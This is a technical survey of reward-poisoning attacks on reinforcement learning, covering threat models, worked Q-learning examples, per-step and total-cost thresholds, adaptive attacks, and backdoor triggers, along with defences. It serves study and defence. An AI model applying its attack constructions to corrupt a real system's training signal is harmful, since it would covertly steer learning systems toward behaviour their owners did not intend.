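# Adversarial manipulation of reward signals in deep reinforcement learning: known attack classes and their limits

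## How an agent learns from reward and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, the program contains a neural network, which lets it handle inputs such as video, where almost every frame is new. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists Go, StarCraft II, autonomous driving and mobile robotics among the fields that deep reinforcement learning has advanced.

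The reward defines the task, so anyone who can tamper with it during training can change what the program learns to do without touching the program's code. The *learner* is the program under attack together with its training algorithm. The *true reward* for a step is the one the environment or its sensors produced, and the *delivered reward* is the one the learner receives after any tampering. A learner that exploits a flawed reward without outside tampering is a different problem.

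### One update, with and without tampering

Researchers usually describe the learner's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each state and action, and a function that assigns a reward to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Often the learner sees only part of the state, such as a camera image, called its observation. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state.

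The learner tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy environment with five states in a row, where the learner moves left or right. The move that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns −0.1. If γ is 0.9 and the learner is three moves from the goal, going straight there has a return of −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62.

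The Q-function, written Q(s, a), gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. A learner that knew these values would simply pick the action with the largest one. Q-learning starts from guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the delivered reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target, which is the number in square brackets.

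Suppose α = 0.5 and the learner is three moves from the goal. Its current estimates are 0.40 for moving right and 0.30 for moving left, and its highest estimate for the state to the right is 0.80. It moves right. The true reward is −0.1, but an attacker subtracts 0.5 from it.

| | True reward delivered | Altered reward delivered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward r | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Target, r + 0.9 × 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
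| New estimate for right | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Estimate for left | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Action the learner now prefers | right | left |

Changing one reward was enough to reverse the learner's preference, and the change also affects later updates. Suppose the learner is next one state further back and moves right, and the attacker leaves this reward alone. The target for that step uses the highest estimate in the state whose value the attacker has just corrupted. Without the attack, the target would have been −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.51, or about 0.36. It is now −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.17, although the reward on this step was true.

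The learner can recover if it moves right once more from the corrupted state and receives the true reward, which raises the estimate from 0.26 to 0.44 and restores its preference for right. But it now prefers left there, so it may not move right again until it does so by chance, in one of the random actions that Q-learners occasionally take to explore. Much of an attacker's leverage comes from using altered rewards to change which experience the learner gathers next, including the experience that would have corrected its estimates.

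### What deep learning changes

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table of Q-values with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last four frames of a game and outputs a Q-value for every action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared gap between its output and the same target as before. The learner stores each step in a replay buffer as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and trains on small batches drawn from the buffer at random, so it reuses a reward each time it draws that record. In the baseline used by Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, the buffer held the last million steps and the learner drew 32 records for every four new ones, so it used each record eight times on average. Their method draws records more often when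 the gap between estimate and target is large. An altered reward that produces a large gap would therefore be replayed more often, at least until the network has learned it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the version that appears most often in later attack studies. The learner runs its current policy for a while, then computes an advantage for each action it took. The advantage is the sum of the discounted rewards that followed and the estimated value of the final state, minus the estimated value of the state where it took the action. The learner then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move at once. In the pseudocode in *A2C is a special case of PPO* (2022), the learner stores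 the reward at each step and reads it when it computes the advantages at the end of the run. Rewards affect the policy through these advantages, and one altered reward changes the advantage of its own step and, with a discount, those of earlier steps in the same run.

An altered reward stays available for training much longer in a replay buffer than in PPO. A typical replay buffer is a first-in, first-out queue, as *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes it, so an altered reward in a buffer of a million steps can be used in updates for the next million steps. PPO makes several passes over a batch and then collects a fresh one. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) sets out this cycle formally. The altered reward is soon gone, but it leaves a slightly different policy, which collects the next batch.

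Ordinary engineering choices also affect what an attacker can achieve. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, because game scores differ so much in scale. If an attacker acts before clipping, changing a reward of 1 to −50 has the same effect as changing it to −1, but clipping does not weaken the sign reversal itself. If the attacker acts after clipping, it does not limit the size of the change.

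### The path of a reward

In a working system, several pieces of software, and sometimes people, produce the reward r, which is just an input in the equations. An attacker can interfere at each stage in a different way.

The reward may come from a program, a sensor or a user. An Atari emulator reports the change in score. A car learning to keep its lane gets its reward from camera and GPS readings. A recommender system counts clicks, purchases or the time a user spends on a page, and other human feedback can also serve as reward. Tampering with the reward at its source may require no access to the system. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user answers a friendly chatbot with anger, which the software decodes as a negative reward. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) mentions fake clicks, and real clicks that an attacker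 blocks before they reach the learner.

An attacker may also change the environment, so that the altered reward is in a sense real. Sun and colleagues give the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. Someone adds a second piece during training and later removes it, but the mouse keeps looking for it. A simulator that the learner's developer did not write gives an attacker a similar opportunity. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack that uses this kind of access and compares it with earlier attacks that needed to read and write the learner's rewards.

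Next, some code turns the raw signal into a number, for instance by converting distance from the centre of the lane into a score. An attacker who can edit that code can deliver any reward, while one who can only corrupt the measurement is limited to the code's usual range of rewards. On a robot, this code shares the processor with many other tasks, so a compromised scheduler can delay or drop a reward even if it cannot rewrite it.

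The reward then travels to the learner, and an attacker who intercepts the connection can replace it on the way. The learner then stores the reward in memory. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into this memory could rewrite the stored states and rewards. They exclude rewritten actions from this category because the learner chose those actions and could easily notice the change. Some learners train entirely on a data set collected beforehand. Zhang and colleagues consider these easier to attack because the attacker can examine all the data before altering any of it. If a learner gathers experience as it trains, the attacker has to decide what to do with each reward without knowing what will come next.

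The last stage is the update, where an attacker with write access could change the learner's weights directly and so would have little reason to manipulate rewards.

Most of the research models this whole path with one equation, in which the delivered reward equals the true reward plus δ, where δ is whatever the attacker added. This makes proofs possible and experiments easy to run, but it leaves out the access an attacker needs, which can differ greatly between systems. The same δ might require a user account in one system and write access to protected memory in another.

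### How attacks differ

Attacks can be classified first by what they alter. A *value attack* changes the size or sign of a reward, as in the worked example. A *timing attack* delays, reorders or drops true rewards without inventing any. In the row of five states, a timing attacker could withhold the reward of 1 that the learner earned at the goal and deliver it later, just after the learner bumped into the left-hand wall. This would leave the reward's value unchanged but falsify its *attribution*, the matching of a reward to the state and action that earned it. Other attacks alter what the learner observes or does. Sun and colleagues give the example of an outside force changing a steering command from 90 degrees to 100. Wu and colleagues classify attacks by whether they disturb the state, action, reward or model. Value and timing attacks would both fall under reward.

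Attacks on reward work only while an agent is learning. Once training ends, the policy is fixed and no longer uses rewards, so tampering with them has no effect. An attacker at that stage typically alters observations instead, for example by changing a few pixels, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. A system that keeps learning after release remains open to reward attacks. The literature calls attacks on training poisoning. *Angel or Demon* (2026) describes poisoning as tampering with the reward function or the recorded transitions so that updates lead towards the attacker's goal. It judges this harder against a learner that makes sequences of decisions than against one that makes single decisions. An example from Sun and colleagues suggests why. An attacker who wants to lower the learner's total reward lures it into the action with the lower immediate reward, but that action leads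 to a state with a much higher reward.

An *untargeted attack* aims only to make the learned policy perform badly. A *targeted attack* aims to make the learner take particular actions in particular states, as specified by a *target policy*. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker specify this policy for only the few states that matter and ignore the rest. Sun and colleagues argue that the untargeted goal is usually harder for an attacker who does not know the environment, since the attacker must first discover what the worst behaviour is. Their argument applies when the attacker wants the lowest possible performance; making the policy mediocre is easier. Measures of success also vary. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scores an untargeted attack by the best policy that the learner finds at any point in training, so the attack fails if the learner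 does well for a while and then collapses.

A *backdoor* is a targeted attack that teaches the learner a behaviour that appears only when the observation contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the image. The attacker wants the trigger to produce the chosen action reliably, and wants the policy to keep earning normal return when the trigger is absent. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* measures both. The second aim helps conceal the attack, since a policy that performs normally gives its owner little reason to inspect it.

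Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker has inside knowledge and a *black-box* attacker lacks it, but studies draw the line in different places, so a success "in the black-box setting" can mean quite different things. For Zhang and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and can read the learner's current Q-table. For Sun and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the learner but has no prior knowledge of the environment. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines black-box strictly, with an attacker who knows which states and actions exist and nothing else about the environment or the learner. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the term to an attacker who faces a series of victims in turn and may assume that they learn with certain performance guarantees.

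The attacker's knowledge of the learner matters most in an *adaptive attack*, which changes rewards according to what the learner has learned so far. A non-adaptive attack applies the same change whenever the same state, action and next state occur. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes a simple adaptive attack on a learner that controls a wireless network. When the learner's estimated Q-value passes a threshold, the attacker either flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. Shrinking every reward by the same factor would not change the best policy, but shrinking rewards only when the learner is doing well makes good behaviour look worse than it is.

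Every study limits the attacker, since one who could deliver any reward at any time would face few obstacles. Zhang and colleagues use a *per-step bound*, Δ, the largest change the attacker may make to any one reward. Others limit or minimise the *attack cost*, which may mean the total change to rewards over training or the number of steps with tampering. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracks both the total change, C, and the largest single change. Sun and colleagues instead use C for the number of training iterations the attacker may tamper with, and separately limit the change within each. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* defines a cost that includes the size of every change and a fixed penalty for each step on which the learner departs from the target policy. For timing attacks, *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement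 Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) caps how many steps late a reward may arrive.

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies *bounded rewards*, where delivered rewards must stay within the range of natural ones, and lets the attacker tamper only on steps where the learner departs from the target policy. Whether an attack is allowed can depend on which limit applies. In the worked example, the attacker changed a reward of −0.1 to −0.6. A per-step bound of 0.5 permits that change, but the bounded-reward rule forbids it because natural rewards in that environment run from −0.1 to 1. An attacker who only rearranges true rewards always satisfies the bounded-reward rule, but can deliver −0.1 in place of 1, a change more than twice as large as the per-step bound allows.

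## Proofs about how large a change to each reward must be

Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied a white-box attacker who may follow any rule, as long as it changes each reward by at most Δ. They proved that if Δ is small enough, a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table still ends up with the right policy, and that if Δ is large enough, the attacker can make it learn almost any policy. They also gave formulas for both thresholds.

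### How far an attack can move the Q-values

Call the values that Q-learning would reach with true rewards the true Q-values. The central theorem is that under any such attack, from some point in training onwards, every entry in the learner's table satisfies

true Q(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ learned Q(s, a) ≤ true Q(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

An attacker who adds Δ to every reward increases the return by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ when γ = 0.9.

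The proof shows that no cleverer scheme can move the values further. It compares the attacked learner with two others that go through the same states and actions, with the same step sizes and starting table. The first always receives the true reward plus Δ, and the second the true reward minus Δ. In the Q-learning update, a higher reward or higher old estimates can never produce a lower new estimate, so the first learner's table stays at or above the attacked learner's in every entry, and the second's stays at or below it. Both of these learners have consistent reward functions, so the standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies, and their tables converge to the true Q-values plus and minus Δ/(1 − γ). The attacked learner's values stay between the two tables, even if the attacker keeps them changing forever.

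The convergence proof applies only if the learner keeps visiting every state and trying every action there. Its step sizes must also shrink, fast enough to average out noise but slowly enough to correct early errors.

### Two thresholds for failure and one for success

Suppose the best action in some state leads another by a gap g in true Q-value. The attack can lower the best action's value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and raise the other's by the same amount, so it cannot reverse their order if Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2. The threshold Δ₁ is the value of this bound when g is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. If Δ is below Δ₁, the learner ends up with the optimal policy in every state.

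An attacker with a target policy has to succeed in every state that the policy specifies, including the hardest one. So Δ₂ uses the largest gap in value, across states, between the best action and the best action the attacker would accept. With changes to each reward smaller than Δ₂, the attacker cannot keep the target policy in place, although the learner's policy may still be wrong in some states.

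For the success threshold, Δ₃, Zhang and colleagues construct an attack. In each target state, the attacker takes the true Q-values, adds Δ/(1 + γ) for the target actions and subtracts the same amount for all others. This gives a table of desired values. The attacker then runs the Q-learning equation backwards to find rewards that would produce that table:

delivered reward for (s, a) = desired Q(s, a) − γ · average of max desired Q(s′, a′)

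Changing the desired values by Δ/(1 + γ) changes the first term by the same amount and the second by at most γΔ/(1 + γ), so no reward changes by more than Δ. The target action has the highest value once 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the gap, so Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/2 times the gap used for Δ₂.

### A worked example with two actions

In an environment with one state and two actions, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. With γ = 0.9, always choosing A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while choosing B once and then always A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the gap is 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose B. The table gives the thresholds for this example and for the row of five states. In the row, the attacker wants the learner to move right in every state except the left-most, where it should keep bumping into the wall.

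| Threshold | Formula | Guarantee | Two actions | Row of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Δ₁ | (1 − γ)/2 × smallest gap | Below it, the learner ends up with the optimal policy | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
| Δ₂ | (1 − γ)/2 × largest gap to overcome | Below it, the attacker cannot keep the target policy in place | 0.05 | 0.0069 |
| Δ₃ | (1 + γ)/2 × largest gap to overcome | Above it, a known attack succeeds | 0.95 | 0.132 |

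The theorems leave the two-action case open for changes between 0.05 and 0.95, but simple arithmetic resolves much of that range. Suppose the attacker always subtracts δ from A's reward and adds δ to B's, so the rewards become 1 − δ and δ. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the learner comes to prefer the one with the larger immediate reward. The rewards are equal at δ = 0.5, so this constant attack works for any δ above 0.5.

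The lower certificate is ten times smaller than the tie because it is calculated as if the attacker could lower A's value by 10Δ and raise B's by 10Δ at once. The first requires lowering all the learner's future rewards, and the second requires raising them. A fixed attack cannot do both, but one that changes over time partly can. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and the learner seldom tries B. The attacker first adds 0.1 to every reward, until the values reach 11 for A and 10 for B. The attacker then starts subtracting 0.1 from A's rewards, and A's value falls towards 9. Because the learner seldom tries B, its estimate of B's value is still near 10 from when rewards were being raised, so it switches to B.

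The switch does not last. The next target for B is 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, and B's estimate soon drops below A's. To keep the learner on B permanently, the attacker needs a Δ of at least 0.5. The value of always choosing B is at most 10Δ, and choosing A once and then returning to B is worth at least 1 − Δ plus 0.9 times that value. B stays ahead only if its value is at least 10 − 10Δ, so 10Δ must be at least 10 − 10Δ, with a tie at Δ = 0.5. In this example, then, the certificate of 0.05 also rules out recurring temporary reversals.

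The upper threshold is high because the constructed attack keeps both actions' values high. At Δ = 0.95, it aims for a value of 9.5 for both, halfway between the true values. Sustaining 9.5 indefinitely requires a reward of 0.95 for B on every step, while A's reward needs to fall by only 0.05. The unvarying attack lets both values fall to 5, which a reward of 0.5 is enough to sustain. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the target action's lead above Δ₃ as 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). This expression is negative at Δ = 0.6, where the unvarying attack already succeeds, so it describes the constructed attack and not the best one available.

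A longer planning horizon moves the certificates' thresholds further apart. With γ = 0.99, the gap in the example is still 1 and the tie is still at 0.5, but the thresholds become 0.005 and 0.995. Zhang and colleagues use the formulas to suggest designing rewards so that good actions lead bad ones by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten would do this and raise all three thresholds tenfold, but it helps only if the attacker's Δ does not grow along with the rewards.

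The results above also assume a limit Δ on the change to each reward. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) removed this limit and bounded only the fraction of rewards that the attacker corrupts. In their example, two actions lead to equally good futures but give immediate rewards of d and −d. With d = 1, suppose the attacker replaces one reward in a hundred, delivering −199 for the good action and 199 for the bad one. The average rewards become −1 and 1, which reverses the ranking of the two actions. Larger changes move the Q-values as far as the attacker wants. Q-learning with shrinking step sizes averages its rewards, so rare large changes do as much damage as constant small ones. With a per-step limit of 5, corrupting the same one percent would shift each average by at most 0.05.

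### Attacks that never vary

A year before Zhang and colleagues, Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, restricted their analysis to non-adaptive attacks, which they call stealthy because consistent falsification is hard to detect. They write of costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the learner minimises them.

Restricting the attack to one that never varies makes the mathematics much simpler, because the learner is then solving a different decision problem and Q-learning converges to that problem's solution. Huang and Zhu obtain the same limit on the change in Q-values, the size of the falsification divided by 1 − γ. They use it to define a "robust region" around the true costs, in which every falsification is too small to produce the target policy. If size means the largest single change, the radius of this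 region is Δ₂. Zhang and colleagues in effect showed that the same radius holds against attackers who vary their tampering.

Huang and Zhu also give an exact condition for success, which Zhang and colleagues do not have for varying attacks. The attack succeeds if and only if, from each state, every one-step departure from the target policy has a higher long-run cost under the falsified costs than following the policy throughout. An attacker who knows the environment can search for the smallest falsification that meets this condition. If size is measured by the sum of squared changes, standard optimisation software solves the problem easily. Minimising the number of altered entries is a much harder combinatorial problem.

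One example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and a valve that the learner opens or shuts, with γ = 0.8. Leaving the valve shut when the reservoir is full incurs a cost of 30 per step, so the learner should open it. The attacker wants the valve kept shut so that the reservoir overflows. At the full level, the true Q-values are 8.71 for shutting and −26.61 for opening, a gap of 35.32. The certificate is a tenth of this gap, so changes smaller than 3.53 cannot produce the target policy.

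By the exact condition, an unvarying attack needs much larger changes. In this model a full reservoir stays full while the valve is shut, so the target policy costs 30 on every step, or 150 in total after discounting. The attacker has to make a total cost of 150 look lower than one of −26.61, and each unit of change per step can shift each total by at most 5. The changes must therefore be about 17.66 per step, five times the certificate. In the two-action example the factor was ten. In both cases the factor is 1/(1 − γ), because the target action leads back to the same state and the attacker has to falsify the reward signal every time the action repeats, indefinitely.

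An attacker may not need access to every state. Huang and Zhu give a test for whether falsifying costs in certain states is enough to make the learner adopt the target policy, whatever the true costs are. The test uses only the transition probabilities, the target policy and γ. In the reservoir example, an attacker who can falsify costs only at the full level can still make the learner open the valve at the lowest level, where it should be storing water. The attacker reports a very high cost at the full level for every valve setting, so the learner drains the reservoir to avoid reaching that level. Checking for falsified costs only in the states where the learner misbehaves would miss this attack. The test doesn't limit the size of the changes, so even when it shows that certain states are enough, the attack may still need a large Δ.

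The restriction mostly makes the attack slower. Zhang and colleagues note that the approach can find the unvarying attack that works at the lowest possible Δ, but that it changes rewards by the same amount even when the attacker could make much larger changes. It also cannot respond to what the learner is doing, which matters a great deal when the learner rarely visits the states that the attacker cares about.

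### Why some attacks take exponential time

Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the number of steps on which the learner's Q-table does not yet produce the target policy. In the row of five states, the attacker has to teach the learner to bump into the left-hand wall, which the learner can only learn in the left-most state. The target policy in every other state is to move right, so as the attack succeeds in those states, the learner reaches the left-most state less often.

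The learner then reaches the wall only through a run of exploratory moves to the left. If it explores with probability 0.1, half of those random moves go left, so it moves against its policy with probability 0.05. Each state added to the row multiplies the expected time to reach the far end by about 19. For non-adaptive attacks in general, Zhang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the time the learner needs to try every action in every state, which can grow exponentially with the number of states.

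The Fast Adaptive Attack leads the learner to the states where it must be taught instead of waiting for it to reach them. The attacker uses the current Q-table to calculate how much to change each reward. If the learner takes a desired action, the attacker raises the reward just enough for that action's Q-value to exceed the others after the next update. If it takes another action, the attacker lowers the reward just enough for that action's Q-value to fall below a desired action's. If the learner doesn't explore randomly, teaching it a desired action in a state with A actions takes at most A − 1 visits to that state.

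The attacker works on one target state at a time. It computes the shortest route to that state and uses the basic move to teach the learner the route. Once the learner arrives and has learned the target action, the attacker moves on to the next target state while preserving the target actions already taught. The order matters because those actions can keep the learner from reaching later target states. If the attacker began with the second state from the left, for example, the learner would always turn right there and, unless it explored, could never reach the wall. The algorithm therefore starts with the target states farthest from the learner's starting point.

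In simulations from 2020 on the row of five states, the attack constructed for Δ₃, run with Δ = 0.2, left the learner off the target policy for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000, compared with about 30 for the Fast Adaptive Attack with Δ = 1. On rows of 3 to 12 states with Δ = 2, this time grew exponentially with the number of states for the best non-adaptive attack the researchers found and roughly linearly for the adaptive ones.

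The speed depends on strong assumptions:

- **A large Δ.** The guarantee holds only if the per-step bound never cuts off a change that the basic move calls for. In the two-action example, pushing A's estimate from 10 to below 9 in one update takes a change of just over 1/α, where α is the step size. With α = 0.9, the value in all the tabular simulations, that is about 1.1. With α = 0.01 it is about 100. On the row of five, Δ = 1 was enough, and at Δ = 0.1 adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.
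- **Few target states.** The bound on the time contains the factor (number of actions ÷ exploration probability) raised to the number of target states. With two actions and an exploration probability of 0.1, each extra target state multiplies it by 20. The time is polynomial only if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. This looks pessimistic, since the rows in the simulations had a target action in every state and the time still grew linearly.
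- **Full knowledge.** The attacker needs the environment's transition probabilities to plan the routes and the learner's current Q-table to calculate each change.

### What does not carry over to neural networks

The argument with two companion learners assumes that values are stored in a table, where updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Updating a neural network changes its output for many states at once. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes networks as recognising features of states rather than individual states, which can lead them to confuse one state with another. A higher reward in one state might then lower the estimate in another, and the attacked learner's values would no longer lie between those of its companions.

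The companions might not converge either. Q-learning with a network combines function approximation, updates based on the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one it is learning about. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad because it can make the estimates unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that DQN counters the problem with a replay buffer and a target network, which is a separate copy of the network that supplies the update targets, but that the guarantees for tabular Q-learning do not automatically extend to DQN. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a six-state example from 1995 in which, without any attacker, the weights of a simple linear approximation grow without limit under repeated Q-learning updates. No bound proportional to Δ can hold for a learner that may diverge on true rewards.

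*Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) considers a learner that only estimates the value of a fixed policy, using data from that policy and a weighted sum of fixed features. The usual bound holds for this learner, so its estimates shift by at most the change in costs divided by 1 − γ, where both are measured as averages that give more weight to often-visited states. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable linear version of Q-learning that uses a target network and truncated values, which makes a similar bound at least conceivable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues learn linear models of control tasks and apply their theory to those models, but they caution that the guarantees may not hold for the original environments.

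The proofs also assume that step sizes shrink during training, which often isn't true in practice. Shrinking step sizes give each new reward less weight, so isolated tampering averages out. With a fixed step size, recent rewards keep their full influence throughout training. In an environment without randomness, like the row of five, the companions still settle and the failure thresholds still apply. If rewards or transitions are random, the estimates keep fluctuating, and an attacker can wait until a fluctuation nearly closes the gap.

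The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the learner visits every state repeatedly. A learner that works from video cannot rely on returning to exactly the same state to correct an error. Even for a learner that uses a table, the theorem does not bound how long it takes to become safe, and if covering every state takes exponential time, training may end long before then. The attacker's influence over which states the learner visits adds to the problem, and recent theory still assumes it away. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) proves that a learner with robust averaging can limit the lasting error to the order of the square root of the fraction of corrupted rewards, and that no method can do fundamentally better. But the learner it analyzes gathers data with a fixed policy that tries every action in every state, so corrupted rewards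 never affect which states it visits.

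## Proofs about total cost, reward limits and environments that resist attack

The per-step thresholds don't specify how long the attacker has to keep tampering. In the two-action example, where action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, an attacker can make the learner prefer B by lowering A's reward and raising B's by just over 0.5 each. But the attacker then has to change the reward by that amount on every step for as long as training lasts. Different false rewards make the total change far smaller.

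### Paying only when the learner deviates

Suppose the attacker leaves B's reward at 0 and delivers −0.1 whenever the learner chooses A. Each change is now 1.1, about twice as large as before. But B looks better by 0.1, and the attacker changes nothing when the learner chooses B. The total cost is 1.1 multiplied by the number of times the learner chooses A.

The learner's own performance guarantee limits how often it chooses A. *Regret* is the total reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. A *no-regret learner* has regret that grows more slowly than training time, so its average regret per step goes to zero. This attack never varies, so the learner in effect faces an ordinary environment in which B is the best action and each choice of A adds 0.1 to its regret. If its regret after T steps is √T, it has chosen A at most 10√T times. After a million steps, that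 is at most 10,000 choices of A and a total cost of 11,000, compared with over 500,000 for the attack that changes both rewards. After 100 million steps, the cost per step is ten times lower than after a million.

A learner with a better guarantee can therefore be steered with less total change to its rewards. A learner that explores at a fixed rate, as many deep Q-learners do, has no such guarantee and can require a large total change. If it explores at random on 10% of steps and half of those choices fall on A, the attacker has to change rewards by an average of 0.055 per step indefinitely.

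### Unbounded and bounded rewards

Rangi and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, applied this strategy to learners that train for T episodes of H steps each. Their results cover any learner whose regret is proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

With unbounded rewards, they prove that an attacker can make such a learner follow any target policy at a cost of order √T, without knowing the environment's average rewards or transition probabilities in advance. In an environment with several states, a low reward may not discourage an action that leads to a valuable state. Calculating each action's future value would require the transition probabilities, so the attacker estimates only the average rewards and assumes the largest possible future gain from deviating. If n steps remain after the current one, that gain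 is at most n times the difference between the highest and lowest average reward. When the learner deviates, the attacker replaces its reward with the target action's average reward minus this maximum gain and a small margin. According to the researchers, the attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also estimates the transition probabilities, and its cost grows in proportion to T.

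The drawback is that the individual changes are large. If average rewards run from 0 to 1 and an episode has ten steps, a deviation on the first step results in a delivered reward between about −8 and −9. A simple check on the range of rewards would catch this.

Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker cannot achieve some targets under the bounded-reward rule, which here keeps rewards between 0 and 1. Their example has two states and episodes of two steps. At each step, the learner can stay in its current state or switch. Switching gives a reward of 1 from either state, while staying gives 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. The attacker wants the learner to always stay.

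From state 1, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can reduce the switching reward to 0 but no lower. A learner that switches and then stays in state 2 still earns 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, because staying in state 2 is the target action and the attacker may not change its reward. So no permitted attack can make the target policy the best one.

The result depends on both restrictions. If the attacker could deliver −0.2 for switching, the alternative would earn only 0.4 and the attack would succeed. The paper bans altering the rewards for target actions because the learner ends up taking those actions nearly all the time, and each alteration would add to the attacker's cost. That reasoning holds only in states that the target policy visits, so the ban is wider than its purpose requires. If every episode starts in state 1, a learner that follows the target policy never sees state 2.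 The attacker could then lower the reward for staying in state 2 from 0.6 to 0.2 and incur a cost only after the learner had deviated. Switching and then staying would earn 0.2, less than the target policy's 0.5, with every delivered reward still between 0 and 1. If a fixed share of episodes starts in state 2, the attacker can no longer avoid the cost of this change, because it would arise in all of those episodes.

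An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions avoids this problem. When the learner tries to switch, the attacker makes it stay and delivers a reward of 0, so deviating on the first step from state 1 earns at most 0 + 0.25. Rangi and colleagues prove that this combination works for any target policy against any learner with regret of order √T. The total of altered rewards and replaced actions is also of order √T, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. This total is inversely proportional to the smallest average reward of any target action, because a deviation always earns 0, so that smallest reward is the margin by which the target looks better.

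Replacing actions without altering rewards is not enough. In the same example, a learner that tries to switch but is made to stay receives 0.25, the same reward as for choosing to stay, so the attacker can at best make the two choices tie.

### Learners that tolerate corruption

Some learners have a guarantee that their regret grows only gradually with the total corruption, C. This guarantee also sets a minimum on the corruption an attack needs. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) describes a learner whose regret is of order √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T and the learner's average regret still goes to zero, so it cannot be following an inferior target policy most of the time. Rangi and colleagues conclude that no attack with total corruption below order √T can steer every learner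 whose regret is of order √T, so their own attack uses as little corruption as possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

Later work seems at first to contradict the claim that an attack with a total cost of √T defeats every learner with regret of order √T. An early guarantee, in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), multiplied C by √T, so it guaranteed nothing once C reached √T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) improved the regret to order √T + C, even when the learner does not know C. The method runs several learners side by side, each assuming a different amount of corruption, and works out which assumption fits. Its regret grows more slowly than T whenever C does, including when C is of order √T.

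The two results measure corruption differently. In Wei and colleagues' setting, the adversary decides how to corrupt a round before the learner acts, and C includes the largest change planned for any action in that round, even if the learner doesn't take that action. The attack on action A would add 1.1 to C on every step, or 1.1 million over a million steps, although the attacker alters at most 10,000 rewards. Because C grows in proportion to the length of training, the guarantee offers no protection against this attack.

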